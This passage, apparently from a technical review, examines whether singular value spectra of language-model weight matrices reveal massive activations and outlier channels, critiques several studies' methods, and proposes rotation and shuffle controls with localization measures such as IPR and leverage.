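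The same special weights can be placed in matrices the size of those in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 channels and 8,192 neurons, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 in the other entries. By the earlier formula, a single weight must exceed 64 standard deviations, or 3.2, to produce an outlier singular value. The special weights of 2, 2 and 3 are all below that. Each matrix has a top singular value of about 6.8, as it would with noise alone, but the layer still turns an input of 9 into an output of about 972 in one channel and around 16 in the others.

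Mao and colleagues argue that Sun and colleagues' near-identity assumption about SiLU approximately holds in only one of their six models, LLaMA-2-7B. But they compare the full list of gate values, and most neurons have little to do with the massive activation. In the noisy toy layer, with an input of 9 in one channel and zero elsewhere, the same comparison gives a cosine similarity of about 0.92 and a length ratio of 0.63, even though SiLU barely changes the gate value of the only neuron that matters for the massive activation.

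The low figures for the Qwen models therefore do not rule out quadratic growth, but they make it risky to compute Uₖ by summing over all neurons, because the sum includes neurons that SiLU shuts off. The identity approximation also gets the sign wrong. It predicts 972 for an input of −9, but the real output is almost zero. The formula from Mao and colleagues handles both problems, so it is the safer version of the quadratic account, although it is exact only in the limit of very large inputs.

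### Three outcomes with the same spectra

In the toy layer without noise, we can rotate the neuron side of the down matrix and leave the gate and up matrices unchanged. If the rotation spreads each neuron evenly over all 8,192 neurons, the down matrix still has a single nonzero singular value of 3, but the weight of 3 becomes 8,192 weights of plus or minus 0.033. The active neuron still has a value of 324, but the output's magnitude falls from 972 to about 11.

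Adjusting the neighboring matrices cannot in general undo a rotation of the neurons, as in the earlier ReLU example. Rotating the whole residual stream instead preserves the output's length but spreads the output over all 2,048 channels.

| Change | Singular values of the three matrices | Length of output | Largest value in any channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 3 | 972 | 972 |
| Rotate the whole stream | 2, 2, 3 | 972 | 21 |
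| Rotate only the neuron side of the down matrix | 2, 2, 3 | 11 | 11 |

The original layer has a massive activation. The layer with the rotated stream computes the same function but has no outlier channel. It also has no trigger channel, because the input of 9 has become plus or minus 0.2 in every channel. The third layer has lost the mechanism. All three have the same singular values, so their spectra cannot show which one produces a massive activation.

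### What an SVD of each matrix would find

An SVD can show signs of the mechanism in a real model only if the special weights are large enough relative to the rest. Under the random-matrix baseline, column 1417 of LLaMA-3.2-1B's down matrix would need to be at least 1.73 times as long as a typical column to produce an outlier singular value. The same threshold applies to row 1417 of the gate and up matrices. If all three fall below it, the spectra contain no visible sign of the neuron.

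If they pass it, the spectra show part of the mechanism. Suppose the noise in the toy layer has a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.05. Noise alone would give each matrix a top singular value of about 2.7. With the special weights, the top values are about 3.0 in the gate and up matrices and 3.7 in the down matrix. An analyst would see a modest outlier in each matrix and might correctly call it low-rank structure, but that label doesn't show that the three outliers belong to the same neuron, or that together they can produce a value of 972.

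The singular vectors would help much more. In the same example, the top left singular vector of the down matrix has about 89 percent of its squared length on the correct channel, and the top right singular vector has about 71 percent on the correct neuron. An analyst could look up that neuron in the gate and up matrices, find the two weights of 2 on the same channel, and calculate the output. The SVD would help find the neuron, but the explanation would depend on individual coordinates and on all three matrices.

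Wang and colleagues come closest to a purely spectral explanation. They approximated the feed-forward step in the second block of LLaMA2-7B with one matrix, which combines the normalization gains, a linear fit to the gated part and the down matrix. They then fed each of this matrix's right singular vectors through the real feed-forward layer. Only the top singular vector produced an extremely long output. Tokens in first position had a component of about 1.5 along that direction, and the same tokens in second position usually had a much smaller one. Removing the component eliminated the long vectors, but the model then produced random text.

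So an SVD can identify the direction that triggers a massive activation if it is applied to the matrix for the combined step. That matrix is not stored in the model, and its singular values do not show which channels become extreme.

This evidence also weakens *S2D*'s claim that inflated top singular values are the main cause of outliers, at least for massive activations in gated language models. A large singular value in the down matrix can make the output larger, but much of the growth happens before that matrix is applied, when the gate and up values are multiplied together.

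On balance, the spectrum of one weight matrix cannot reveal the mechanism, although it may show one of its parts. It is still unknown how visible that part is in real models, because none of these studies reports how the important columns relate to the singular vectors of their matrices. The calculation is simple. Column j of a down matrix has squared length

Σᵣ sᵣ²Vⱼᵣ²,

where sᵣ is the r-th singular value and Vⱼᵣ is the j-th entry of the r-th right singular vector. For column 1417 of LLaMA-3.2-1B, researchers could report which term contributes the most to this sum, what share it contributes, and how much of that term's two singular vectors lies on neuron 1417 and on the channels with massive activations.

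If one high-ranking term in the SVD of the down matrix supplies most of the column and its vectors are localized, reading those vectors exposes part of the mechanism. A high-ranking term with spread-out vectors would look like ordinary low-rank structure. If the column is divided among hundreds of terms, an analyst who keeps only the largest ones could miss it. The same calculation for row 1417 of the gate and up matrices would show whether the other two parts of the mechanism are easier to find.

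## Do large entries and large singular values mark the same attention weights?

Dewage and colleagues measured large singular values and large entries in the same matrices. They examined the query, key, value and output matrices of 11 pre-trained transformers (for Phi-3-mini, only the output matrices) with three detectors:

- A spectral cut treats singular values above an estimated Marchenko–Pastur edge as signal and the rest as bulk.
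- An entry cut marks every weight more than four standard deviations from zero.
- A channel test, described earlier, looks for stream channels with unusually long columns or rows of weights.

Rotating the residual stream would not change the results of the spectral cut, but it could change those of the other two. The study could therefore show how far the two kinds of measurement agree. But the spectral cut is far too low for many of the matrices, and one of the main tables seems to contain the wrong quantity.

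### A spectral cut that flags noise

The Marchenko–Pastur edge depends on the variance of the noise, which Dewage and colleagues estimate as

σ̂² = median(s²) / (1 + γ),

where γ is the ratio of the matrix's dimensions and the squared singular values have the same scaling as before. The edge formula then puts the cut at

median(s²) × (1 + √γ)² / (1 + γ).

For a square matrix, this is twice the median, so the cut flags every singular value more than 1.41 times the median one.

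The estimate is wrong because it uses σ²(1 + γ) as the median of the Marchenko–Pastur law, when that value is the midpoint between the law's two edges. In a square random matrix, the squared singular values cluster near zero, and their median is only 0.653σ², while the midpoint is 2σ². The estimated variance is therefore about a third of the true one.

The singular values of a square random matrix, divided by σ√n, have density √(4 − x²)/π between 0 and 2. The cut falls at √(2 × 0.653) = 1.14 instead of at the upper edge, 2, so it flags 31.4 percent of the singular values of pure noise, or about 1,288 out of 4,096.

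Dewage and colleagues report an average of 1,518.7 flagged singular values per query matrix in LLaMA-2-7B, or 37.1 percent of the total. Noise alone would account for all but about 230 of these, so the total flagged is clearly not a count of signals. The difference of about 230 is not an estimate of the number of learned directions either, because training can also change the median.

They warn that their formula is approximate and suggest that it could misplace the cut for matrices with unusual shapes. But the error is largest for square matrices and shrinks as the matrix becomes more elongated.

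In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/√3*, Gavish and Donoho (2013) estimate the noise level using the true median of the law. The table below compares the cuts, each as a multiple of the median singular value.

| Matrix | Cut in the 11-model study | Correct noise edge | Gavish and Donoho's threshold | Share of pure noise that the study's cut flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 1.41 | 2.48 | 2.86 | 31.4% |
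| 1,024 × 4,096 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.84 | 13.4% |

Gavish and Donoho's threshold is above the noise edge because it is chosen to recover a low-rank pattern as accurately as possible. When a singular value is just above the edge, its singular vectors point so far from the true pattern that including its term increases the error. For a square matrix, the error can be about five times as large as it would be without the term.

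Replacing the variance estimate is an easy correction, but it does not guarantee a clean split between signal and noise, because the bulk may also contain learned structure.

### The effect of grouped-query attention

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head. LLaMA-3-8B uses this design, and its key and value matrices are 1,024 by 4,096, compared with 4,096 by 4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B.

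Dewage and colleagues found about one-sixth as many flagged singular values in the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B as in those of LLaMA-2-7B. They call this sparsification and conclude that value matrices under grouped-query attention lack a clean separation between signal and noise.

Pure noise would show an even larger drop. The smaller matrix has a quarter as many singular values, and the cut flags 13.4 percent of them instead of 31.4 percent, so the expected count falls about ninefold, from about 1,288 to just under 140. The reported drop is therefore not evidence that grouped-query attention changes what value matrices learn.

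The same problem affects the finding that query matrices have the most spectral outliers. In a model with grouped-query attention, the query matrix is larger and closer to square than the key and value matrices, so the cut would flag more of its singular values even without training. LLaMA-2-7B allows a fairer comparison because all four of its attention matrices have the same shape.

### Removing the flagged singular values

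The ablation results could occur even if some of the flagged singular values are not signals. In Mistral-7B, setting the flagged values to zero reduced accuracy from 0.814 to 0.256 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation from four options, where guessing gives 0.25. Accuracy on the MMLU and PIQA tests also fell close to chance.

As a control, Dewage and colleagues removed the same number of singular values from the bulk. This did much less damage, but it still lowered scores by 6 to 13 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

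However, the two removals differ in size. In a random square matrix, the flagged 31.4 percent of singular values account for 72 percent of the squared Frobenius norm, while the same number chosen at random from the bulk account for only 13 percent. Removing the flagged values should therefore do more damage, wherever the cutoff lies.

A fairer test would remove the same squared norm in each ablation. In the random example, the top 150 or so terms hold as much squared norm as the 1,288 terms from the bulk. If removing about 150 top terms from a trained model did far more damage than removing the 1,288 bulk terms, the size of the strongest directions would not fully explain their importance.

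The original ablation shows that Mistral-7B cannot work without its large singular terms, but not that the cut separates learned structure from noise or that the important terms lie on particular channels.

### How many large entries are there?

Dewage and colleagues also give a table of totals for entry-level outliers, which lists 48,599 for the query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B. Their separate table of spectral counts gives 1,518.7 per layer, and the model has 32 layers:

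1,518.7 × 32 = 48,598.4.

The two figures agree to within rounding, since 48,599 divided by 32 is 1,518.72. The values labeled as entries in the table therefore seem to be singular values.

The ablations provide another reason to think so. For LLaMA-3-8B, Dewage and colleagues removed 883,337 large query entries, which differs from the total in their table. The number removed cannot be a count of singular values, because the 32 query matrices have 4,096 singular values each, or only 131,072 in total.

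The ablation counts are therefore the better guide to how common large entries are. About one in 15,800 Gaussian weights lies more than four standard deviations from zero. At that rate, all 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B would contain the following numbers of such weights.

| Matrices | Total weights | Expected beyond four standard deviations | Number removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 536.9 million | 34,000 | 883,337 | 26 |
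| Key | 134.2 million | 8,500 | 234,239 | 28 |

Chance would explain only about 4 percent of the large entries. But the excess does not show that individual weights are the important units, because a few long rows could also produce it. If 1 percent of a matrix's rows were three times as long as the others, and the entries within each row were Gaussian, about 0.17 percent of all the weights would exceed four standard deviations, close to the 0.16 percent observed in the query matrices. Of these large weights, 98 percent would lie in the long rows.

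Dewage and colleagues' maps of large entries show bands along rows of the query matrices and columns of the output matrices. These rows and columns correspond to the attention heads' internal dimensions, not to residual stream channels. The bands are therefore good evidence of uneven structure inside the heads, but only weak evidence about the coordinates of the residual stream.

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from activations. It identifies rows, about 1 percent of the query matrix, that create outliers in the queries when the matching input channels have none. Setting every weight in these rows to their mean hurt accuracy more than doing the same to a random 1 percent of rows. Key matrices behaved similarly, but value matrices did not.

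Removing the 234,239 large key entries from LLaMA-3-8B, 0.17 percent of its key weights, lowered its MMLU score by 21.8 points. That is a large drop for so few weights, but each is more than four standard deviations from zero, so together they hold at least 2.8 percent of the squared norm, more than 16 times the share of an equal number of typical weights. Each key head also serves four query heads, so an error in one key head affects all four.

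Pruning tests by Subramanian and colleagues showed that size alone does not make a weight important. The key-matrix result may instead be due to the number of entries removed, or to damage to whole rows.

Extreme weights are also found mostly outside the attention matrices. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the largest value in each column with the column's mean. In LLaMA2-7B, the highest ratios are mostly in the feed-forward down-projection matrices of the second layer and the last two layers. A cutoff on entry size applied only to attention weights would miss these extreme weights.

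### Channels that stand out in every layer

The channel test gives the study's strongest evidence about the residual stream. In all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B, it flagged channel 2533 in the query matrix and channel 1512 in the output matrix.

Chance cannot explain this. If each layer flagged 5 percent of its 4,096 channels at random, the probability that any channel would be flagged in all 32 layers would be about one in 10³⁸. The result also does not depend on the faulty spectral cut.

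Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already identified channel 2533 from activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They found that the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B occur in channels 1415 and 2533, mainly at the first token and the first period or line break. Up to four of the roughly 40,000 values in a hidden state are extreme. Setting them to zero where they first appear reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, but replacing them with their average values left it at 68.94 percent. Accuracy therefore depends on these values, but they vary very little with the text.

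Channel 1512 is not one of the two massive-activation channels, but it could be an outlier feature, a channel with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues used the criteria of Dettmers and colleagues to find ten such features in LLaMA2-7B, none of which was a massive-activation channel. Checking whether channel 1512 is among the ten would be simple.

The channel test also flagged channels that researchers had identified years earlier in older models. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found channels 308 and 381 in BERT-base and channel 588 in RoBERTa, mainly from the LayerNorm gains and biases. They also looked for matrix rows whose summed absolute weights were more than three standard deviations from the average. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) reports that removing channel 588 does the most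 damage where its size most closely follows how common each token is.

A long row or column can identify an important channel without causing its importance. Kovaleva and colleagues saw no significant change when they zeroed the flagged rows in BERT's linear layers, but zeroing the LayerNorm gains and biases of the same channels had a large effect, even though it changed very few parameters.

| Model | Numbers set to zero | Loss before | Loss, outlier channels | Loss, random channels |
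|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.32 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

Searching for the largest gains would not have been enough to find these channels. In BERT-base, channel 381 had the smallest gain of all 768 channels in six consecutive layers. Zeroing the 24 largest gains and their biases raised the loss only to 2.74.

This matters for channel 2533 because a query matrix receives the stream after normalization. If the gain on that channel is unusually small, the column might be long only to compensate. To find out how strongly the layer reads the channel, researchers would have to fold the gains into the matrix before measuring the column. Channel 1512 doesn't have this problem, because LLaMA-2-7B adds the output of the attention matrix directly to the stream.

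Even a very prominent channel may not be essential. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removes the channel with the largest activations from each of two models and tests them on a small set of math problems. LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion, produced repetitive loops without its channel 3848, while Llama-3.1-8B lost only a little accuracy. Channel 3848's activations were up to five times as large as the next-largest outlier in LLaDA-8B, whereas no single channel dominated in Llama-3.1-8B.

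The channel test and the spectrum can give different results for the same matrix. *Small Singular Values Matter* reports no strong spectral outliers in attention output matrices, yet channel 1512 stands out in every output matrix of LLaMA-2-7B. Both can be true because a row in a square matrix can be much longer than the rest and still fall below the threshold for spectral detection, which is 1.41 times the usual length.

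### A direct count of shared weights

*Intrinsic Structure as a Proxy for Saliency* (Landge, Patil and colleagues, 2025) counts how often different methods select the same weights in DistilBERT, a small language model. The goal was to keep a few weights at full precision and store the rest in 4 bits.

Their method keeps the top eight singular terms of a matrix and selects the weights with the largest magnitudes in that approximation. They compared it with two methods that use activations as well as weights. AWQ multiplies a weight's magnitude by the size of the activations it receives. SpQR estimates how much changing a weight would affect the layer's output by dividing the squared weight by a term from the inverse Hessian.

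The overlap with SpQR reached 67 percent when each method selected only a few weights, and the overlap with AWQ was about 30 percent. Each percentage is the number of weights that both methods selected divided by the number that at least one selected. When two methods select the same number of weights, an overlap of 67 percent means that they share about 80 percent of their selections, and 30 percent means that they share about 46 percent.

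This is evidence that terms with large singular values and important individual weights can coincide. In a random 768 by 768 matrix, the top eight terms account for only about 4 percent of the squared norm, so they would reproduce very little of a typical large weight.

The effect on accuracy is less convincing. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the SVD method scored 66.06 percent and both alternatives scored 65.34 percent. That is a difference of two examples in a validation set of 277.

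Landge and colleagues interpret the overlap as a link between the singular value spectrum and the curvature of the loss, but their selection also uses the singular vectors. Rotating those vectors would change which weights are selected without changing the spectrum, so the evidence supports using the full SVD rather than the singular values alone.

Repeating this count with the terms that Dewage and colleagues flagged would require a noise baseline. In a random square matrix, their cutoff keeps so many terms that the approximation reproduces, on average, 72 percent of each large weight. A high overlap would therefore be unsurprising even without training.

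### The missing rotation control

Dewage and colleagues suggest shuffled weights and randomly initialized models as controls for future work on large entries. Shuffling a matrix would show whether the bands could arise by chance, but it would not change the number of large entries. A randomly initialized model would show how many large entries to expect before training. Neither control tests whether the axes of the residual stream are special.

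To test whether the large entries depend on the basis, researchers could fold the normalization gains into the weights, count and remove the large entries, and then do the same in a copy of the model with a randomly rotated residual stream. The two models would compute the same function before any entries were removed. The table below gives the expected counts of large entries for three simple sets of query matrices with the same dimensions as LLaMA-3-8B's.

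| Structure of the query matrices | Large entries before rotation | Large entries after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian weights, all of the same scale | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| 1% of stream columns are three times as long | 910,000 | 34,000 |
| 1% of head rows are three times as long | 910,000 | 910,000 |

Unlike the original counts, the rotated counts can distinguish long stream columns from long head rows, because rotation gives all the columns about the same length but leaves each row's length unchanged. Dewage and colleagues found row bands in query matrices, which suggests that many large entries would remain after rotation.

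The ablation should also remove the same number of entries from both copies. Otherwise, the rotated model might lose less accuracy because it has fewer entries beyond the cutoff. If removing the largest entries did much more damage in the stored coordinates than in the rotated ones, the result would depend on the stored stream axes. Similar damage in both would suggest that it depends on the heads' internal dimensions or on the total amount of weight removed.

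Each singular term rotates with the stream, so removing the flagged singular values should harm both copies equally, apart from rounding error. The fall in HellaSwag accuracy from 0.814 to 0.256 therefore cannot show whether Mistral-7B has a privileged basis.

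## Do singular vectors and rotation tests recover the missing information?

The singular values of a matrix cannot show that a pattern lies on one channel, but its singular vectors can. Measuring how concentrated these vectors are on individual channels takes only a little more work than computing the singular values. However, the vectors may miss a localized direction when their singular values are nearly equal, and a localization score is hard to interpret without knowing what a random direction would score.

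### Measuring localization

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) of a unit vector v is the sum of the fourth powers of its entries:

IPR(v) = v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + … + vₙ⁴.

The IPR equals 1 if v has a single nonzero entry, and 1/k if v has k nonzero entries of equal size. Its reciprocal is therefore a rough count of the coordinates that v uses. A random direction has an IPR of about 3/n, because each of its n entries behaves like a Gaussian sample with variance 1/n, whose average fourth power is 3/n². If the entries average zero, n times the IPR is their kurtosis, which researchers also measure for activations.

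A second approach tests whether a singular vector's entries look Gaussian. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the vector's m entries with a Gaussian of mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m. They took a large p-value as a sign that the vector contains only noise.

The earlier 1,024 by 1,024 example, with a rank-one pattern of strength 3, shows how the two measures differ. The table gives approximate values for the top right singular vector. The gap is the largest difference between the two cumulative curves. The test rejects at the 5 percent level when the gap exceeds about 0.04.

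| Added to the noise | Largest share on one coordinate | IPR | Coordinates used (1/IPR) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 89% | 0.79 | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| All entries equal | 0.4% | 0.0014 | 720 | 0.60 |
| A pattern along random directions | 1% | 0.0029 | 340 | 0.03 |
| Nothing | 1% | 0.0029 | 340 | 0.03 |

The IPR separates the one-entry pattern from everything else. The Gaussian test rejects both the one-entry pattern and the evenly spread pattern, the latter more strongly. It does not reject the pattern along random directions, although that pattern's singular value is just as far above the noise. A rejection is therefore not evidence of localization, and a vector with a large p-value may still contain signal.

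The Gaussian test can also miss a localized part of a vector. Suppose one coordinate holds 10 percent of the vector's squared length and the other 1,023 entries are random. The IPR is then about 0.012, more than four times the value for a random vector. But the 1,023 random entries still look almost Gaussian, so the expected gap from a Gaussian distribution is only about 0.01. The test would usually reject the vector only if the one coordinate held at least roughly a quarter of the squared length.

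### What researchers have measured

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) uses three localization metrics. One is an entropy, and another divides the sum of a vector's absolute entries by the largest of them. The third, the participation ratio, is ‖v‖₂/‖v‖₄, which equals IPR^(−1/4) for a unit vector. The fourth root compresses the scale, so with 1,024 coordinates the participation ratio is about 4.3 for a random vector and 1 for a vector with a single nonzero coordinate, while their IPRs differ by a factor of about 340.

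Martin and Mahoney applied all three to the first fully connected layer of MiniAlexNet, a small image classifier, over ten training runs. Vectors whose singular values were outliers tended to be more localized than those in the bulk. The effect was weaker in the next layer, where the outliers were closer to the bulk, and stronger when training included explicit regularization. For the larger pre-trained networks, AlexNet and InceptionV3, they report the shapes of the spectra but not localization.

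The MiniAlexNet vectors have one entry for each of the layer's 384 output neurons. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so some alignment with the neurons is unsurprising.

Thamm and colleagues also studied image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG19. Most singular vectors passed their Gaussian test, and in most layers only those with the largest singular values failed. The IPR gave the same result for those vectors.

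Both measures were averaged over 15 neighboring singular values, which can hide a single localized vector in the p-values but still reveal it in the IPRs. If 14 random vectors have an average p-value of 0.5 and one localized vector has a p-value of 0, the group's average is 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected from random vectors alone. If the localized vector has an IPR of 0.79, the group's average IPR is about 0.055, which is 19 times the value for random vectors.

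Applying Thamm and colleagues' procedure to a transformer's residual stream would also require changing which side of each matrix it tests. The procedure tests the shorter side, or the right-hand side if the matrix is square. For the 1,024 by 4,096 key matrix of LLaMA-3-8B, it would therefore test the head dimensions and skip the stream. It would also test the head dimensions of a square attention output matrix, because that matrix writes to the stream on its left-hand side.

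Another of their experiments shows how much learning these tests can miss. They trained a network in a "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move from their starting values. The p-values stayed around 0.5 across the whole spectrum, as they would for random weights. Yet the network classified 50.4 percent of test images correctly, compared with 55.2 percent after ordinary training. Restoring one layer's initial weights lowered accuracy to 42.3 percent, so the small changes to that layer had improved accuracy. Thamm and colleagues recommend analyzing the difference between the final and initial weights instead, which requires the saved initial weights.

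For transformers, the preprint of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports spectra for BERT, Pythia-410m and Llama-3.1-8B, but no IPR, Gaussian test or other measure of localization. It measures each right singular vector's overlap with the activations as its largest dot product with any eigenvector of the inputs' covariance matrix. In one of BERT's feed-forward input matrices, this overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum, compared with about 0.11 for two unrelated sets of axes in 768 dimensions.

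Rotating the stream would not change this overlap, but the experiment already produces the vectors needed for a localization test. BERT has known outlier channels, so some of the covariance eigenvectors may lie mostly on those channels. A singular vector that overlaps strongly with one of these eigenvectors would then be partly localized too. Computing the IPR of both vectors would show whether they are localized. The test should include the singular vectors with the smallest singular values, because *Small Singular Values Matter* found that the smallest tenth of the values can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

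The clearest measurement linking localization to the optimizer uses the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights, rather than a weight matrix. In *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) trained a small image classifier with roughly 90,000 weights. The IPR of the Hessian's leading eigenvector rose to about 0.1 under Adam, which corresponds to around ten weights, and fell towards the minimum of about 0.00001 under SGD. This difference disappeared when every training step used the full dataset.

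This is consistent with the evidence that Adam favors the stored axes. But each entry of a Hessian eigenvector corresponds to a single weight, not a stream channel, so the result does not show that the singular vectors of weight matrices are localized. None of these four studies measures how localized a transformer's singular vectors are on the stream side.

### When singular values nearly coincide

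An SVD does not always determine individual singular vectors. Suppose two singular values both equal s. Put their left vectors in the columns of U₂ and their right vectors in the columns of V₂. For any 2 by 2 rotation R,

s U₂V₂ᵀ = s (U₂R)(V₂R)ᵀ,

because RRᵀ is the identity. The rotated vectors are just as valid as the originals, even if the originals are localized and the rotated ones are not.

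Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. Compare two matrices:

- A has rows (5.01, 0) and (0, 4.99).
- B has rows (5, 0.01) and (0.01, 5).

Changing each entry of A by at most 0.01 gives B, and this turns fully localized right singular vectors into fully spread ones. Both matrices have singular values 5.01 and 4.99. The right singular vectors of A are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with an IPR of 1. Those of B are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each with an IPR of 0.5, the lowest possible value in two dimensions.

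The same off-diagonal term turns the singular vectors further from the axes when the singular values are closer together. In a matrix with rows (s + δ, ε) and (ε, s − δ), where s is larger than δ and ε, the vectors turn by an angle φ with tan 2φ = ε/δ. For B, δ is zero and the angle is 45 degrees. With δ = 0.1 and the same ε of 0.01, the angle is only about 3 degrees.

Singular vectors of isolated outliers are therefore fairly safe to interpret one at a time, but those in the bulk are not. If a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is scaled so that its largest singular value is about 2, its singular values are on average about 0.0005 apart, so even small perturbations can mix the corresponding vectors.

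The remedy is to measure the whole group. If k singular vectors have nearly equal singular values, define the leverage of channel j as the sum of their squared entries on that channel:

ℓⱼ = Vⱼ₁² + Vⱼ₂² + … + Vⱼₖ².

The leverage of channel j is the squared length of row j of the matrix whose columns are the k vectors. Mixing the vectors multiplies that matrix on the right by a rotation, which preserves the length of every row, so the leverage does not change. Leverage ranges from 0, when none of the vectors has a component on the channel, to 1, when the channel lies entirely in their span. Its average over the n channels is always k/n.

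Suppose a matrix that reads from 4,096 channels has 100 nearly equal singular values. One of the corresponding directions lies entirely on channel 100, and the other 99 are random. After thorough mixing, each of the 100 vectors has about 1 percent of its squared length on channel 100. Their average IPR is about 0.0010, only slightly above the random value of 0.0007. But the leverage of channel 100 is still 1, compared with an average of 0.024 across all channels and a maximum of about 0.04 in a random 100-dimensional space.

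The coherence of the space is its largest leverage divided by the average leverage, which is about 41 in this example. Candès and colleagues' incoherence condition limits how large the coherence can be for each side of the low-rank part.

Larger groups give less information. A group with all 4,096 right singular vectors gives every channel a leverage of 1, whatever the weights are. Dewage and colleagues' cut would flag 1,288 vectors in pure noise. In a group of that size, the average leverage is 0.31, and because leverage cannot exceed 1, no channel can exceed about three times the average. The group should contain only vectors whose singular values are close to one another and separated from the rest.

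Marjankowska and colleagues point out that individual eigenvectors can change even when the subspace they span is stable. Under Adam, the leading eigenvector in their experiments changed throughout training, but its IPR followed a steady trend. Localization can therefore persist while the vectors change, so tracking one vector by its rank would give incomplete information.

### The rotation control

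The IPR of a random direction is a useful baseline for a single vector's IPR, but not for other statistics, such as the largest entry or the longest column. Randomly rotated copies of the matrix provide a baseline for all of these statistics.

Rotating the stream side of a matrix that reads from the stream changes only the quantities that depend on the stream's axes, such as column norms and the IPR of the right singular vectors. If the rotation is random, these quantities take the values they would have in randomly chosen axes.

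With 99 independent rotations, the control becomes a simple significance test. If the stored axes were no different from random ones, the original matrix and its 99 rotated versions would all be equally likely to have the longest column, so the original would have it with a probability of 1 percent. But in a large matrix even a trivial difference can be significant, so the size of the difference also matters. A column 1.2 times as long as the longest rotated one is much less interesting than one three times as long.

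### The shuffle control

A second control finds out whether large individual weights are enough to produce an outlier singular value. Martin and Mahoney shuffled the entries of trained matrices in 2018 to obtain a noise baseline. Martin and Hinrichs turned shuffling into a diagnostic in *SETOL* (2025), and WeightWatcher, an open-source tool for analyzing weight matrices, carries it out automatically. The test works as follows:

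1. Move every weight of the matrix to a random position.
2. Compute the spectrum of the shuffled matrix and fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to it.
3. Count the eigenvalues above the fitted edge, with a margin for the usual random variation at the edge.

The outliers that remain after shuffling the weights are called correlation traps. The name is confusing because these outliers don't depend on correlations between weights, which shuffling destroys.

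In the example with one added entry of strength 3, shuffling moves the entry but leaves the top singular value at about 3.33. If the same strength is spread over one column instead, shuffling scatters the column's 1,024 weights over the whole matrix, and the top singular value falls to about 2.01. The shuffling control therefore distinguishes a single large weight from a column with a large norm, which have the same spectrum before shuffling.

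A nonzero average weight also survives shuffling. If the pattern adds 3/1,024 to every weight, no weight is unusually large, but the shuffled matrix has the same average, so its top singular value is again about 3.33. *SETOL* links traps to an unusually large average element. Subtracting the average weight before shuffling removes this cause of traps, so any trap must come from the spread of the weights.

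In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) used traps to detect overfitting in networks that grok, meaning they fit their training data early but generalize to new data only much later. When training continued after grokking, test accuracy fell again while training accuracy stayed near perfect. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, average test accuracy dropped from 97 to 68 percent as the average number of traps per matrix rose from 0 to 4.9. An image classifier and a GPT-2-style model followed the same pattern.

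They prefer this test to a list of the largest weights because any cutoff for "large" would be arbitrary. That objection is fair, but shuffling also has a cutoff, which depends on the size of the matrix. By the earlier formula, a single weight must exceed about 11 standard deviations to produce an outlier in a 128 by 128 matrix, and 64 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Trap counts from small and large models are therefore not comparable.

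Prakash and Martin also found that several large or moderately large weights often cause a trap together. Weights that are each below the threshold can do this if they land in the same row or column, where strengths a and b combine to √(a² + b²). The number of traps can therefore vary between shuffles, as Prakash and Martin observed, so it is sensible to shuffle many times.

A spectrum can contain traps even when its bulk fits the Marchenko–Pastur distribution well. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) explains that each outlier is only one of M eigenvalues, so a few traps can leave the limiting bulk intact. With 4,096 eigenvalues, one trap is about 0.02 percent of the spectrum.

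### The full procedure

The measures and controls form a procedure for any matrix that reads from the stream. The same procedure applies to a matrix that writes to the stream, with the roles of rows and columns swapped.

1. Fold the normalization gains into the matrix. For LayerNorm, also remove the all-ones component on the stream side.
2. Record the largest entry, the kurtosis of the entries, and the row and column norms. Compute the IPR of each isolated outlier's singular vectors on both sides, and the leverage of each channel for groups of nearly equal singular values.
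3. Rotate the stream side at random and record everything again. Repeat with new rotations.
4. Return to the unrotated matrix, subtract the average weight, shuffle the entries and recompute the singular values. Repeat with new shuffles.
5. Do the same for other layers and check whether the same channels stand out.

Folding has to come first because a long column may only compensate for a small gain. The results then have fairly direct interpretations.

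| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Some columns are long, but not after rotation | The structure depends on the stream's channels |
| Some rows are long, and still are after rotation | The structure depends on neurons or head dimensions |
| The stream-side vector is no more localized than in rotated copies | The direction is not tied to a few channels |
| An outlier singular value survives shuffling | Large individual weights are enough to produce it |
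| An outlier singular value disappears after shuffling | It depends on how the weights are arranged |
| The same channel stands out in many layers | The channel has an unusual role across the network |

The last result also needs a baseline. Suppose an analyst lists the ten longest of 1,024 columns in each of 24 layers. If the lists were random, one or two channels would appear on three or more of them, and the chance that even one channel would appear on six or more would be about one in 10,000. The analyst should count each layer once because its query, key and value matrices usually share the same gains, so one large gain would lengthen the same column in all three.

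### An invented query matrix

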